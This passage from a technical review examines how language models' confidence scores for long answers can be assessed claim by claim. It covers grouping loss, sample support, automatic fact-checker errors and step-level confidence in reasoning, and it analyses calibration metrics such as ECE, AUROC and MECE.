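The first term disappears when s = m, but the second doesn't depend on s. The lowest possible Brier score for one answer is therefore m(1 − m). For a set of answers, it is the average of m(1 − m), weighted by the number of claims each contributes. This minimum is 0.25 when half the claims are true, 0.16 when 80% are true and about 0.05 when 95% are true. It is zero only when the claims are all true or all false. The same result holds whether s comes from token probabilities, sampling, trained confidence or any other source.

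Pooling claims from different answers can hide the problem. Suppose a set of biographies are all the same length, half of them are 90% true and half are 50% true, and each claim's score is the fraction of claims in its biography that are true. The AUROC across the whole set is 0.74 because true claims come more often from the better biographies, but it is still 0.5 within each biography, where every claim has the same score.

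Statisticians call the underlying problem *grouping loss*. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, illustrate it with a calibrated cancer-risk score of 0.6. Of the people who receive this score, 60% have cancer, but they could consist of one subgroup in which everyone has it and another in which only 20% do. The expected Brier score has three parts:

Brier = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

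The grouping loss is the variance of the true probabilities among items with the same score. The irreducible loss is the loss that would remain if every item's score were its true probability.

This decomposition shows how much separate scores could help with the two biographies at the start. If every claim gets 0.8, the expected Brier score is 0.16 for both. For the first biography, 0.09 of this is grouping loss and 0.07 is irreducible, so correct scores for each claim would cut the expected score by more than half. For the second, all 0.16 is irreducible, so scoring the claims separately would not help, because the model has no information about which of them is most likely to be false.

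Grouping loss also occurs in language models when every answer contains just one claim. Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, asked Mistral-7B for the birth years of 5,000 people and scored each answer by its consistency with other samples. Confidence closely matched accuracy overall, but when they split the people by nationality, calibration was satisfactory for Americans and French people and very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. Even claim-level scores can therefore hide such differences, and a whole-response score makes this worse by putting every claim in an answer into the same group.

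### The effect of length

Another problem with the strict target is that the chance of a completely correct answer shrinks as the answer gets longer. If each claim has a 0.95 probability of being true and the claims are independent, the chance that all n claims are true is 0.95^n.

| Number of claims | Chance that every claim is true | Expected share of true claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
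| 5 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.95 |

A user who rejects every answer scoring below 0.5 would reject the 20-claim answer, even though 19 of its claims are true on average. Each claim would need about a 0.989 probability of being true to raise the answer's strict score to 0.8.

A strict score of 0.9 guarantees a score of at least 0.9 for every claim, whatever the length of the answer, but long answers seldom score that high. Mohri and Hashimoto manually checked 50 biographies written by GPT-4 and found that only about 25% to 30% contained no false or unverifiable claims.

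The share of correct claims also falls as responses get longer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies and found that the share of supported claims dropped from 94.5% at about 100 words to 90.5% at about 500 words. They attribute the drop mainly to the model exhausting its more reliable knowledge and adding less certain details.

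In one experiment, the biographies averaged about 60 claims after the first sentence, of which 90.8% were supported. If errors were independent and equally likely in every claim, only about 0.3% of the biographies would be free of errors after the first sentence. Almost all would then get the same label, whether they contained one false claim or 30. The real share of error-free biographies is probably higher, since some people are much easier to write about than others.

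### What training on the total can teach

To earn the highest reward under RLCR, Damani and colleagues' method, a model must accurately estimate how likely its whole response is to be correct, but it doesn't have to identify where an error is likely to be.

Partial credit wouldn't change this. Suppose the correctness y is the share of true claims, so the Torvik biography gets 0.8 instead of 0 or 1. The reward becomes

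R = 0.8 − (q − 0.8)²

where q is the stated confidence. It is highest at q = 0.8, whichever of the five claims is false. A model that knows the birth year is the weak point and a model that knows only that it has probably made one mistake would therefore state the same confidence and earn the same reward.

Training on the total can still make the biography more accurate. If the model sometimes writes the correct year, 1881, and sometimes writes 1874, the versions with 1881 will get a higher reward on average, though the signal for any one claim is noisy. But the reward gives the model no reason to mark the year as doubtful when it still writes 1874.

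### Errors that come together

So far each biography has had one error. But if the model confuses Torvik with another botanist, nearly everything it writes about her may be wrong. One low score would then be a good warning about nearly every claim.

The limit m(1 − m) shows how much this matters. Suppose ten biographies contain five claims each, and ten of the 50 claims are false.

| Where the ten false claims are | Lowest possible Brier score with one score per biography |
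|---|---|
| One in each biography | 0.16 |
| Five in one biography and one in each of five others | 0.08 |
| Five in each of two biographies | 0.00 |

In the last case, a model that could identify the two wrong biographies could do as well with one score per biography as with one per claim.

A model can realistically get a whole response wrong by mistaking one person for another. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) tested whether models map a slightly altered name to a well-known person with a similar name. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so for 66.0% of these names and Gemini 3.8 Flash for 95.3%. This may help if the user misspelled the name, but if the name belongs to someone else, a biography of the famous person will be wrong throughout.

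*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) examines biographies that combine facts about several people with the same name. It uses 500 ambiguous names, which match an average of 4.6 Wikipedia entries each. Each fact in such a biography may be true of somebody, but only some are true of the person the user asked about. The share of true claims is therefore again between 0 and 1, and a single score can't show which claims are about someone else.

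*FActScore* found that biographies of rarer people contained a larger share of unsupported claims, which a whole-response score could reflect. It also found that the later parts of a biography were less accurate than the earlier parts, but a single score for the whole biography can't show that difference.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether errors cluster in GPT-4o's biographies. They marked each claim as supported or unsupported and found that the correlation between errors was only about 0.1 for neighbouring claims and close to zero for claims further apart. They also made the first sentence less accurate and let the model continue. The share of supported claims fell only from 92.0% to 91.5% in the second sentence, but rose from 90.8% to 91.2% across all the text after the first sentence.

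This is good evidence against long chains of errors in these biographies, but not against mistaken identity. The correlation compares each claim with the average for its own biography, so a biography in which every claim is false has no variation to measure. A biography with the wrong birth date can also still describe the right person, because the rest of the first sentence helps identify them.

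The large effect in another experiment may not be evidence of much stronger links between errors. In *From Architecture to Output* (2026), replacing an early false fact with the correct one reduced the share of answers with a later error from 92.5% to 48.1%, but replacing it with a different false fact reduced later errors about as much. Nearly all the original answers had later errors, so perhaps almost any new continuation would have looked better.

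A single score can be a useful warning that the model knows little about a subject or is describing the wrong person. It is much less useful for a mostly accurate biography with one or two mistakes, where the user most needs to know which claims to check.

### Learning about claims from group labels

A label for each answer could still teach a model something about individual claims, because similar claims appear in many answers. Suppose biographies without a birth year are always completely correct, while those with one are 80% correct. Comparing the two groups would suggest that the errors are in the birth years, even if nobody had labeled individual claims.

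Researchers call this *learning from label proportions*. Yu, Choromanski and colleagues (*On Learning from Label Proportions*, 2014) study a learner that is given the items in each group and the share that are positive, but not which ones. It trains a classifier for individual items so that its predictions match the share in every group. They prove that this can work under certain conditions, for example when most groups are nearly all positive or nearly all negative. If every item in a group has the same label, the share reveals all the labels.

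Mixed groups are harder. If at most a share η of each group has the less common label, and the classifier always predicts the right proportion, Yu and colleagues' result guarantees that at least 1 − 2η of its predictions are correct. For the Torvik biography η is 0.2, so the guarantee is 60%. A classifier that correctly labels one claim false, but chooses the birthplace instead of the birth year, is wrong about both and scores exactly 60%. When every group is half positive and half negative, the guarantee falls to zero, and a classifier can match every proportion while getting every item wrong.

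The way the groups form matters too. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Learning from Label Proportions via Moment Matching* that most methods assume random groups, and find that these methods do worse when similar items are grouped together. The claims in a biography are not a random group, because they all concern one person and several may come from the same source.

Ma and colleagues address this by matching more than the average, including the share of pairs in which both items are positive. If the claims in the two biographies at the start are independent, the expected share of pairs with two true claims is 0.6175 for the first and 0.64 for the second. Over many similar biographies, pair counts could reveal this difference, which the average of 0.8 hides. But the first biography's share would still be 0.6175 if the doubtful claim were the birthplace instead of the birth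 year. To learn that birth years are the problem, the classifier still has to compare biographies with different mixtures of claims.

The strict label carries even less information than a proportion. Training on it is a case of what Yu and colleagues describe as *multiple instance learning*, in which each label shows only whether a group contains at least one positive item. Here a "positive" item is a false claim, so a response with one false claim gets the same label as a response with five.

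Group labels can therefore replace some claim labels during training, but the classifiers in these studies still make a separate prediction for each item. If a model learns from group labels to give birth years low confidence, users can't see this if it outputs only one score for the whole biography.

### Information the model doesn't report

The model may already have information about each claim that the single score leaves out, and there is good evidence for this. When *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* scored the claims in biographies separately, the best method reached an AUROC of 0.84. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* reports a mean confidence of 0.92 for supported claims and 0.83 for contradicted ones, although only five claims were contradicted.

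Mohri and Hashimoto scored each claim in biographies written by GPT-4 by how many of five new samples also contained it, then removed the lowest-scoring claims. This raised the share of biographies with no false or unverifiable claims to about 80% while keeping around half of the claims. Removing claims at random would have lost far more true ones for the same improvement.

This objection is compatible with the argument about single scores. The first model in the opening example may correctly estimate a 0.2 probability that the birth year is right, but if it reports only the mean, 0.8, the user can't recover that estimate.

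### The same methods with a smaller unit

The limit comes from scoring the response as a whole, so it isn't a reason to abandon P(True), sampling or proper scoring rules. One can ask the model whether a single claim is true, or count how many sampled responses support it. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) describes methods that score individual claims in these ways and then combine the scores into one for the response.

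*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* shows that scoring claims separately can help even if the user wants only one number for the whole response. For biographies by Llama 3 8B, P(True) applied to the whole response had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.451 as an estimate of the share of true claims. When the model judged each claim separately, the response-level ECE was 0.272. Measuring agreement among samples claim by claim lowered it to 0.056, compared with 0.374 for semantic entropy calculated on whole responses. Part of the improvement may arise because a model asked whether an entire biography is true might count it as false if any claim is false, while the test measured the share of true claims.

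Proper scoring rules also give different results when applied to each claim rather than to the whole response. Of the two sets of scores with a mean of 0.82, the first has its low score on the false birth year and the second on the true birthplace. Comparing the mean with the share of claims that are true, 0.8, gives both sets a squared error of 0.0004. Scoring each claim gives the first set a Brier score of 0.02 and the second 0.28. Lower Brier scores are better, so a reward based on them would favour the set that identifies the error.

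Scoring smaller units, such as single claims, still can't reveal an error that the model makes consistently and with high confidence. *DECK* (2026), which classifies false answers by consistency and confidence, gives the example of a biography that repeats a common misconception and contains invented dates. It proposes classifying each claim separately, but has not yet tested this on long answers. Sampling several answers might expose the invented dates, but the misconception would probably appear every time and receive its own high score.

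## What do studies find when they check each claim?

To test whether claim scores catch real errors, researchers need many model-written answers with every claim marked true or false. Marking them by hand is slow and expensive, so most studies use another language model. Their results therefore depend on how well that model checks the claims, as well as on the confidence scores.

### Splitting and checking an answer

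The procedure comes from *FActScore*, published in 2023, which used it to measure how accurate long texts are. Calibration studies add the last two steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims. For example, "Torvik, who was born in 1874, grew up in Bergen" becomes "Elna Torvik was born in 1874" and "Elna Torvik grew up in Bergen".
2. A checker, usually also a language model, compares each claim with a source such as Wikipedia and marks it as supported or not.
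3. A confidence method gives each claim a score without using the marks.
4. The researchers compare the scores with the marks.

Splitting the sentence means that the checker never has to call it "partly supported". But *OpenFActScore* (2025) lists three assumptions that the method still relies on: whether the source supports a claim is not debatable, every claim matters equally, and the information in the source does not conflict. "Torvik was an influential botanist" breaks the first assumption, and two reference works that give different birth years break the third. A claim can also be true but unsupported because the source doesn't mention it.

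### Scoring a claim without training

To use P(True) on a claim, one puts that claim in the prompt instead of the whole response. Judging each claim alone keeps the other claims from influencing the result, and including the topic in the prompt helps the model identify which person the claim is about. One can also ask the model to rate its confidence in the claim from 0 to 10.

*Sample support* is the agreement score applied to claims. A second model judges whether each sampled answer supports the claim, and the score is the share of answers that do. An answer that doesn't mention the claim counts against it. One variant excludes these answers and divides the number that support the claim by the number that either support or contradict it. The table shows how the two versions might score three claims about Torvik, using 20 samples.

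| Claim | Support | Contradict | Silent | Share of all samples | Share without silent samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in 1874 (false) | 8 | 10 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Won a medal in 1930 (invented) | 1 | 0 | 19 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Edited a local journal (true) | 3 | 0 | 17 | 0.15 | 1.00 |

If the model's other biographies don't mention the medal, that is useful evidence against the claim, because a model that makes up a detail may not make up the same one again. But the same test also counts against the claim about the journal, which is true but not important enough to appear in most biographies.

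In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues introduced a method that avoids samples that don't mention the claim. A language model turns the claim into a question, such as "When was Elna Torvik born?", and the original model answers it several times. The score is high if the answers agree. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* defines a version that compares the answers only with one another, not with the claim. If the model wrote 1874 in the biography but answers 1881 every time, the false claim gets a perfect score.

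### Results from seven models

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* tested all of these methods except generated questions on seven open-weight models from the Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 families. The models wrote biographies of 500 people, answered 1,140 questions on 38 topics (a dataset called LongFact), and described 7,917 entities taken from real conversations with chatbots. GPT-4o split the answers into claims and checked them against Wikipedia and Google Search. Sample support used 20 samples per question.

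The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B on biographies. The last column compares the average score in each biography with its share of true claims.

| Method | ECE per claim | AUROC per claim | ECE after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True), claim alone | 0.326 | 0.745 | 0.272 |
| P(True), with the topic | 0.355 | 0.745 | 0.340 |
| Rating from 0 to 10 | 0.268 | 0.711 | 0.257 |
| Sample support | 0.100 | 0.831 | 0.056 |
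| Sample support without silent samples | 0.374 | 0.642 | 0.358 |

Sample support was clearly the best, and leaving out the silent samples made it the worst.

Comparing its 0.056 with the 0.374 for semantic entropy on whole biographies is a little unfair, because entropy isn't a probability. Rank correlation with the share of true claims, which doesn't have this problem, was 0.42 for semantic entropy and 0.80 for averaged sample support, so scoring the claims separately helped to identify the more accurate biographies.

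The study also concludes that models that look well calibrated on whole responses are less well calibrated on individual claims. This is partly because averaging lets opposite errors cancel. Suppose every biography contains one birth year and one birthplace. The years all get a confidence score of 0.9, but only 70% are true, and the birthplaces all get 0.7, but 90% are true. Every score is off by 0.2, so the claim-level ECE is 0.2. But each biography's average score is 0.8, and 80% of all the claims are true, so the response-level ECE is zero.

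Averaging cancels errors only when some scores are too high and others too low. It nearly halved the ECE of sample support and cut the ECE of Mistral 7B's P(True) with the topic from 0.248 to 0.083. It hardly changed the same method's ECE for Llama, presumably because nearly all of Llama's scores were too high. In a few cases, averaging raised the ECE. For example, Qwen2 7B's ratings on LongFact had an ECE of 0.035 per claim and 0.044 after averaging.

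Brier scores are even less comparable between the two levels. Suppose each claim has a 0.8 probability of being true and gets a confidence score of 0.8. The expected claim-level Brier score is 0.16. For a biography with 25 independent claims, the expected squared difference between 0.8 and the share of true claims is 0.16 / 25, or 0.0064. The response-level score is much lower even though the claims and their probabilities are the same.

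The best method for calibration isn't always the best for finding errors. On LongFact, Llama 3 8B's ratings were better calibrated than sample support (ECE of 0.035 against 0.085) but worse at finding errors (AUROC of 0.669 against 0.773). Larger models' ratings were also better calibrated. On biographies, the ECE of Qwen2's ratings fell from 0.415 for the smallest model to 0.114 for the largest, while the ECE of sample support stayed at about 0.11.

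Combining sample support with the ratings worked better than either alone. For Llama 3 8B on biographies, the best combination lowered the ECE from 0.100 to 0.041 and raised the AUROC from 0.831 to 0.852. Combining two forms of self-assessment, such as ratings and P(True), didn't help.

Scores also changed with a claim's position in the answer. P(True) and the ratings fell as the answer went on, but sample support was lowest in the middle. The study suggests that models tend to begin and end with general statements, which reappear in many samples, and put more specific facts in the middle. A claim can therefore have low support because few samples include that detail, even when there is no reason to doubt it.

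### A comparison of methods on newer models

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, from February 2026, compares more methods on five models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick. The models wrote the same kind of biographies and answered 400 questions about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Gemini 2.5 Flash split the answers into claims and compared them with Wikipedia. The researchers left out subjective claims.

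Their version of sample support used ten samples and a small model that estimates the probability that each sample implies the claim. They also tested graph-based scores, which connect each distinct claim to the samples that support it and measure how central the claim is in that network. The table gives the AUROC range across the five models for the best version of each method.

| Method | Biographies | Science and geography |
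|---|---|---|
| Sample support | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 |
| Graph-based scores | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 |
| Stated confidence | 0.59–0.69 | 0.58–0.65 |
| Agreement on a generated question | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |

The graph-based scores never beat sample support by more than 0.01. Generated questions did badly partly because single claims often make poor questions. "What was Torvik's profession?" may have several correct answers, so different answers don't indicate an error. "Was Torvik a botanist?" gives the answer away. The researchers note that Farquhar and colleagues got better results with larger units that combined several facts.

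Using generated questions also takes a lot of computation. For an answer with 25 claims, this method requires 176 extra pieces of generated text under the study's settings, compared with 31 for the graph-based scores and 11 for sample support. Sample support doesn't need all ten samples, since going from one sample to three raised its AUROC by about 0.05 to 0.07, but going beyond five usually added less than 0.01.

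Scoring whole sentences took less computation than scoring each claim but was less effective, with a best AUROC of 0.65 to 0.72 on biographies. A sentence contained about five claims on average, and one false claim can make the sentence wrong. In Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, 72% of claims were correct, but only 46% of sentences were.

Some of the scores were useful only for ranking. PageRank, one of the graph-based scores, had an AUROC of 0.77 for Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies but an ECE of 0.71. The ECE was high because the PageRank values in a network add up to 1, so when there are many claims, each gets a tiny value. Sample support was much closer to a probability, with an ECE of 0.10 to 0.15 on biographies.

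The researchers then removed the lowest-scoring claims. Discarding half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographical claims raised the share of correct ones from 72% to about 90%. These figures imply that about 55% of the discarded claims were correct. A user who looked up the low-scoring claims instead of deleting them could keep the correct ones.

Claim scores helped less when the goal was one number for the whole response. Averaged sample support correlated at 0.56 to 0.73 with the share of correct claims in a biography. A simpler method, which measures how similar whole answers are to one another, correlated at 0.54 to 0.67 and was almost as good for both GPT models. So the very large advantage of claim scores for Llama 3 8B in the earlier study doesn't seem to hold for every model or whole-response method.

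### Mixed results on short questions

*Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, from August 2026, applied claim scoring to answers from TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. TruthfulQA consists of 817 questions designed to prompt common misconceptions. GPT-4o mini split each answer into claims of at most 15 words, typically three to six per answer. The score for a claim combined two parts:

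score = α × (share of samples containing the claim) + (1 − α) × (self-assessment)

The self-assessment was the claim's average token probability for open models and a stated confidence for closed ones. The researchers chose the weight α separately for each model and dataset where they could, and otherwise set it to 0. They also rescaled the claim scores with temperature or Platt scaling.

The table compares their method with temperature scaling of the whole answer's probability, for GPT-4o.

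| Dataset and method | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, claim scores | 0.006 | 0.208 | 0.623 |
| TriviaQA, temperature scaling | 0.096 | 0.165 | 0.765 |
| TruthfulQA, claim scores | 0.412 | 0.330 | 0.370 |
| TruthfulQA, temperature scaling | 0.118 | 0.027 | 0.408 |

The ECE of 0.006 is impressively low, but the claim scores had a worse Brier score and were worse at separating correct from incorrect. The paper doesn't make clear whether the claim-score results are for single claims or for averages over each answer, so the rows may not be directly comparable.

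On TriviaQA, claim scoring gave a lower ECE than the uncalibrated baseline for only two of the four models with both results, Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o. ECE rose from 0.046 with the baseline to 0.200 with claim scores for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 0.044 to 0.123 for Mistral 7B. These results contradict the paper's summary, which states that claim scoring gave a much lower ECE for every model.

The paper attributes the poor TruthfulQA result to GPT-4o confidently repeating false claims, and an appendix adds that all the samples agreed on them. But α was 0 for this result, so agreement between samples did not affect the score.

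Although GPT-4o's claim scores ranked answers worse than chance, their average error rate across all levels of coverage was only 0.002. If the study calculated this rate in the usual way, it must have marked almost every answer correct. The ECE of 0.412 would then mean that the scores were much too low, not too high. GPT-4o is unlikely to have been right nearly every time on questions designed to mislead, so the marking may be wrong. This result is therefore weak evidence about how claim scores handle misconceptions.

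### Errors by automatic checkers

Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek Flash write five claims about each of 20 people and give a confidence score for each claim. Claude Sonnet 5 then compared the claims with the first 30,000 characters of each person's Wikipedia article, without seeing the confidence scores. It marked 20 of the 100 claims as contradicted. When the researchers checked these 20 by hand, they found that for 15 of them the article either supported the claim or didn't settle the matter.

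After correction, 83 claims were labelled supported, 5 contradicted and 12 undecidable. Without the inspection, the study would have reported four times as many false claims. There could be more false claims among those Sonnet had marked as supported, since the inspection covered only the "contradicted" labels.

The AUROC was 0.884, so the five remaining false claims usually had lower confidence than the true ones. But their mean confidence was 0.83, and someone who saw a score that high would have little reason to look the claim up. With only five false claims, both figures are very uncertain.

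Other studies report lower error rates for their checking. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* reports a manual check of 30 samples that found splitting or checking errors at a rate of 6.4%, which the researchers considered manageable. In the August study, a review of 50 examples suggested that extraction errors affected up to 8% to 12% of claims.

The February comparison suggests that splitting an answer into claims is easier than checking them. Its researchers read 410 claims from 15 answers and found that one misrepresented the answer and 13 didn't make sense out of context. Three other claims were missing. But when the researchers had GPT-4o repeat some of Gemini 2.5 Flash's checking, the two models' verdicts differed on 8% to 11% of claims.

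Even a small error rate in the checker can matter when false claims are rare. Suppose a confidence score ranks every true claim above every false one, but the checker mislabels 5% of claims at random. The table shows the AUROC a study would measure.

| Share of claims that are true | Share of "false" marks that are mistakes | Measured AUROC of a perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 0.95 |
| 90% | 32% | 0.84 |
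| 95% | 50% | 0.75 |

The same checker therefore makes confidence scores look worse as models become more accurate. The effect on results is small for Llama 3 8B, since only about half the claims in its biographies were true, but it could be large for today's strongest models.

Systematic checking errors can also make scores look better than they are. If the checker makes the same mistake as the model, it will mark a confident false claim as correct. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* cites earlier work by Santilli and colleagues showing that such shared biases can distort AUROC.

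### Ranking the claims within one answer

The AUROC figures for biographies all pool claims about many people. As in the earlier example of better and worse biographies, pooling can hide poor ranking within each biography. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) gives an example with ten responses to each of two questions, in which the pooled AUROC is 0.9 but the AUROC within each question is 0.5.

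Pooling could even explain the good results on biographies. Suppose a model's biographies are equally long and range evenly from 0% to 100% true, and each claim's score is the share of true claims in its biography. The pooled AUROC would be 0.83, about the same as sample support achieved for Llama 3 8B. In principle, a score could therefore match that result even if it reflected only how much the model knows about each person.

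Llama's biographies probably did vary a lot. When the researchers rejected the 10% with the lowest confidence, using a combination of methods, the share of true claims rose from 0.475 to 0.528. If every biography counts equally, the rejected ones must have contained almost no true claims. (The corresponding rise for Mistral 7B, from 0.403 to 0.465, is more than equal weighting allows, so this is only a rough guide.)

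Another experiment in the same study gives some evidence that the scores can also distinguish true from false claims about one person. The researchers took five answers to each question, kept only the high-confidence claims, and had GPT-4o combine them into a new answer. The share of true claims rose by 2.6 percentage points for Llama, 3.8 for Mistral and 7.3 for Qwen. These gains are fairly small for scores with a pooled AUROC above 0.8, though they also depend on the threshold and on GPT-4o's rewriting.

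The most direct test is to calculate AUROC separately for each answer that contains both true and false claims, then average the results. None of the biography studies above reports this figure. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* defines such a measure, micro-AUROC, but uses artificial tasks such as multiplying matrices. A program computes the correct value of every entry in advance, so there are no checking errors.

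The study tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found that confidence often failed to separate correct units from incorrect ones. It separated them better when the units were larger, such as whole rows of a matrix. Reasoning before answering made the models more accurate but made their confidence worse at ranking correct units above incorrect ones.

These results give reason to doubt that a good pooled AUROC means good ranking within an answer. They don't show how well sample support would rank the claims in a biography, because the study focused on token probabilities, and entries in a matrix differ greatly from facts about a person.

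## What happens when the error is an early step of reasoning?

In a chain of reasoning, each step uses the ones before it, so one false step near the start can lead to a wrong answer even if every later inference is sound. The claims in a biography depend less on each other. If Elna Torvik's birth year is wrong, her birthplace can still be right, and Zhao and colleagues found little correlation between errors in neighbouring claims.

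### How an early error spreads

He et al. give the example of a model that mistakes a drum in a picture for a shield. The model indicates no uncertainty about the shield, reasons from this mistake to a wrong answer, and still assigns high confidence to the whole response. They attribute the high confidence to the logical coherence of the reasoning.

In another example from their paper, a model must name the Turkish city that the performers in a picture come from. The correct reasoning goes from a dance with drums to the whirling dervishes, then to the Mevlevi order of Sufis, and finally to Konya, where the order began. A model that mistook the drums for shields might think of a different dance and correctly name the city that dance comes from. Its only mistake would be the first step, and the later steps would follow logically from it.

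Suppose a step has a probability r of being right. The answer has a probability a of being correct if the step is right, and b if it is wrong. Then

P(answer correct) = r × a + (1 − r) × b

If the object has a 0.4 chance of being a shield, and a = 0.95 and b = 0.05, the answer has a 0.41 chance of being correct. But a score calculated on the assumption that the object is a shield will be close to 0.95.

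Each token's probability depends on the text already written, so an early error can raise the probability of a wrong answer. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) measured this effect in models that read images and text. In one example, the correct answer is 2 inches, but the model answers 3 inches both with and without written reasoning. As the reasoning converges on 3, the probability of that answer rises above its level without reasoning. By the time the model writes the answer, the answer's probability mostly reflects its consistency with the reasoning.

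In the experiments, reasoning usually made the models more accurate but made token probabilities worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. Agreement among ten samples did not get worse at this ranking and often got better, which makes sense if different samples take different first steps.

A model may also be able to recognise a mistake that it goes on to defend. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, studied questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then justified it with a false claim. When asked separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%. These models are old, but the results suggest that asking for confidence at each step may reveal useful doubts that the finished response doesn't show.

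### A confidence phrase for every sentence

MMBoundary, He and colleagues' method for step-by-step confidence, has two stages of training. Most of their experiments use LLaVA-NEXT, a model with 7 billion parameters. The first stage needs no correct answers:

1. The model writes reasoning for about 19,000 questions about pictures, which gives 55,000 sentences.
2. A program calculates four signals for each sentence. Three come from the model's token probabilities: their length-normalized average, mean token entropy and TokenSAR. The fourth, CLIPScore, measures how well the sentence matches the picture.
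3. The program rescales the signals, averages them with equal weights and converts the result into one of five confidence levels.
4. It adds a phrase for that level to the sentence, chosen at random from 40. The phrases range from "I'm uncertain about this" to "with total certainty".
5. Fine-tuning teaches the model to write both the sentences and the phrases.

A model trained this way could write that the performers are holding shields, "and it may need checking". (The published formula adds CLIPScore to the uncertainty, so a sentence that fits the picture better would count as less certain. Presumably the code reverses it.)

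The five levels depend on how uncertain a sentence is compared with the others, not on how often such sentences are true. A sentence gets one of the two lowest levels only if its uncertainty is more than two standard deviations above the average. At most a fifth of any set of numbers can be that far above the average, so even if half the sentences were false, at least 80% of all sentences would get a phrase from the top three levels.

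He et al. defend the internal signals by comparing them with agreement among samples. On each of three datasets, the two scores differed by only about 0.05 on average. But both can be high when a model consistently makes the same mistake, so their similarity doesn't show that either measures correctness.

The second stage uses reinforcement learning and compares each sentence with a reference chain of reasoning. Let y be 1 if the sentence matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't. Let q be the confidence the model expresses, as a number from 0 to 1, and v the confidence from its internal signals. Each sentence contributes three rewards, which the method averages over the response and weights equally:

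- *Knowledge*: y
- *Calibration*: 1 − 2(y − q)²
- *Agreement with the internal signals*: 1 − 2(v − q)²

The calibration reward applies SaySelf's quadratic reward to each sentence instead of the whole response. On its own, it would be highest when q equals the true probability p. Together with the third reward, it is highest when

q = (p + v) / 2

If the internal signals assign 0.9 confidence to the claim about the shield, but the claim has only a 0.4 chance of being right, the combined reward is highest when the model states 0.65. The combined reward therefore favours calibrated confidence only where the internal signals are already calibrated. Removing the third reward still made the expressed confidence less accurate, perhaps because the internal signals guide training more steadily than the match with a reference chain does.

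The first two rewards amount to correctness minus twice the Brier score. The same weighting led some of Tan and colleagues' models to give up on hard questions, but here the second stage raised accuracy from 76.8% to 83.5% on A-OKVQA, a set of picture questions that require outside knowledge and several steps. The third reward may have helped to prevent a collapse, because a deliberately false sentence with low stated confidence would lose points if the internal signals were still high.

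### Results and the error measure

He and colleagues report the usual ECE for answers and, for sentences, a second measure they call multi-granular expected calibration error (MECE). The table shows the results for A-OKVQA.

| Method | Where the confidence goes | ECE | MECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaySelf | After the whole response | 0.345 | 0.384 | 73.4% |
| RCE | On each sentence, after the response is complete | 0.361 | 0.394 | 78.8% |
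| MMBoundary, first stage only | After each sentence | 0.392 | 0.427 | 76.8% |
| MMBoundary, second stage only | After each sentence | 0.395 | 0.453 | 74.6% |
| MMBoundary | After each sentence | 0.316 | 0.304 | 83.5% |

RCE gives every sentence its own score but has a slightly higher MECE than SaySelf on all three datasets, so sentence-level scores alone did not help. Neither stage of MMBoundary helped on its own either, so the training matters at least as much as the format. Timing might also matter, since RCE scores the shield only after the model has reached an answer that depends on it, but the experiment doesn't isolate this effect.

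He and colleagues don't explain, even in their appendices, how they got a confidence score for each sentence from SaySelf and the other single-score methods. They may have assigned the overall score to every sentence.

The bigger problem is MECE itself. Unlike ECE, it doesn't group items by confidence first. It averages the absolute difference between y and q over the sentences in each response, and then over the responses. For a sentence with a probability p of being correct, the expected error is

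p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

If a claim has a 0.8 probability of being correct, stating 0.8 gives an average error of 0.32, while stating 1 gives only 0.20. Stating 1 gives the lowest average error whenever the probability is above 0.5. MECE therefore rewards overconfidence, and a perfectly calibrated model can score worse than one that ends every sentence "with total certainty".

Better reasoning can lower MECE even when a model's confidence phrases carry no information. If a model always claimed certainty, its MECE would be the share of its sentences that are wrong, so it would match MMBoundary's 0.304 if 69.6% of its sentences were correct. If SaySelf and MMBoundary both always claimed certainty, a difference of eight correct sentences per hundred would account for the whole difference in their MECE.

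This could explain part of the result, because MMBoundary reasoned better. Its F1 score was 0.661, compared with 0.603 for SaySelf. F1 combines the share of a model's sentences that match the reference with the share of the reference they cover. AUROC would be a better test, but He and colleagues report it only for whole responses. SaySelf did slightly better on A-OKVQA (0.687 against 0.664). MMBoundary led by about 0.07 and 0.08 on the other two datasets.

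The marking adds more uncertainty. GPT-4o had the correct answer when it wrote each reference chain, and it then removed whatever it rated unnecessary. It removed a sentence about the saz, a stringed instrument, from the chain about the dervishes. A model that mentioned the saz would probably lose a mark for that sentence even though it is true. Two graduate students checked 150 chains and rated 96.8% of them accurate, but this doesn't test whether the chains include every reasonable step.

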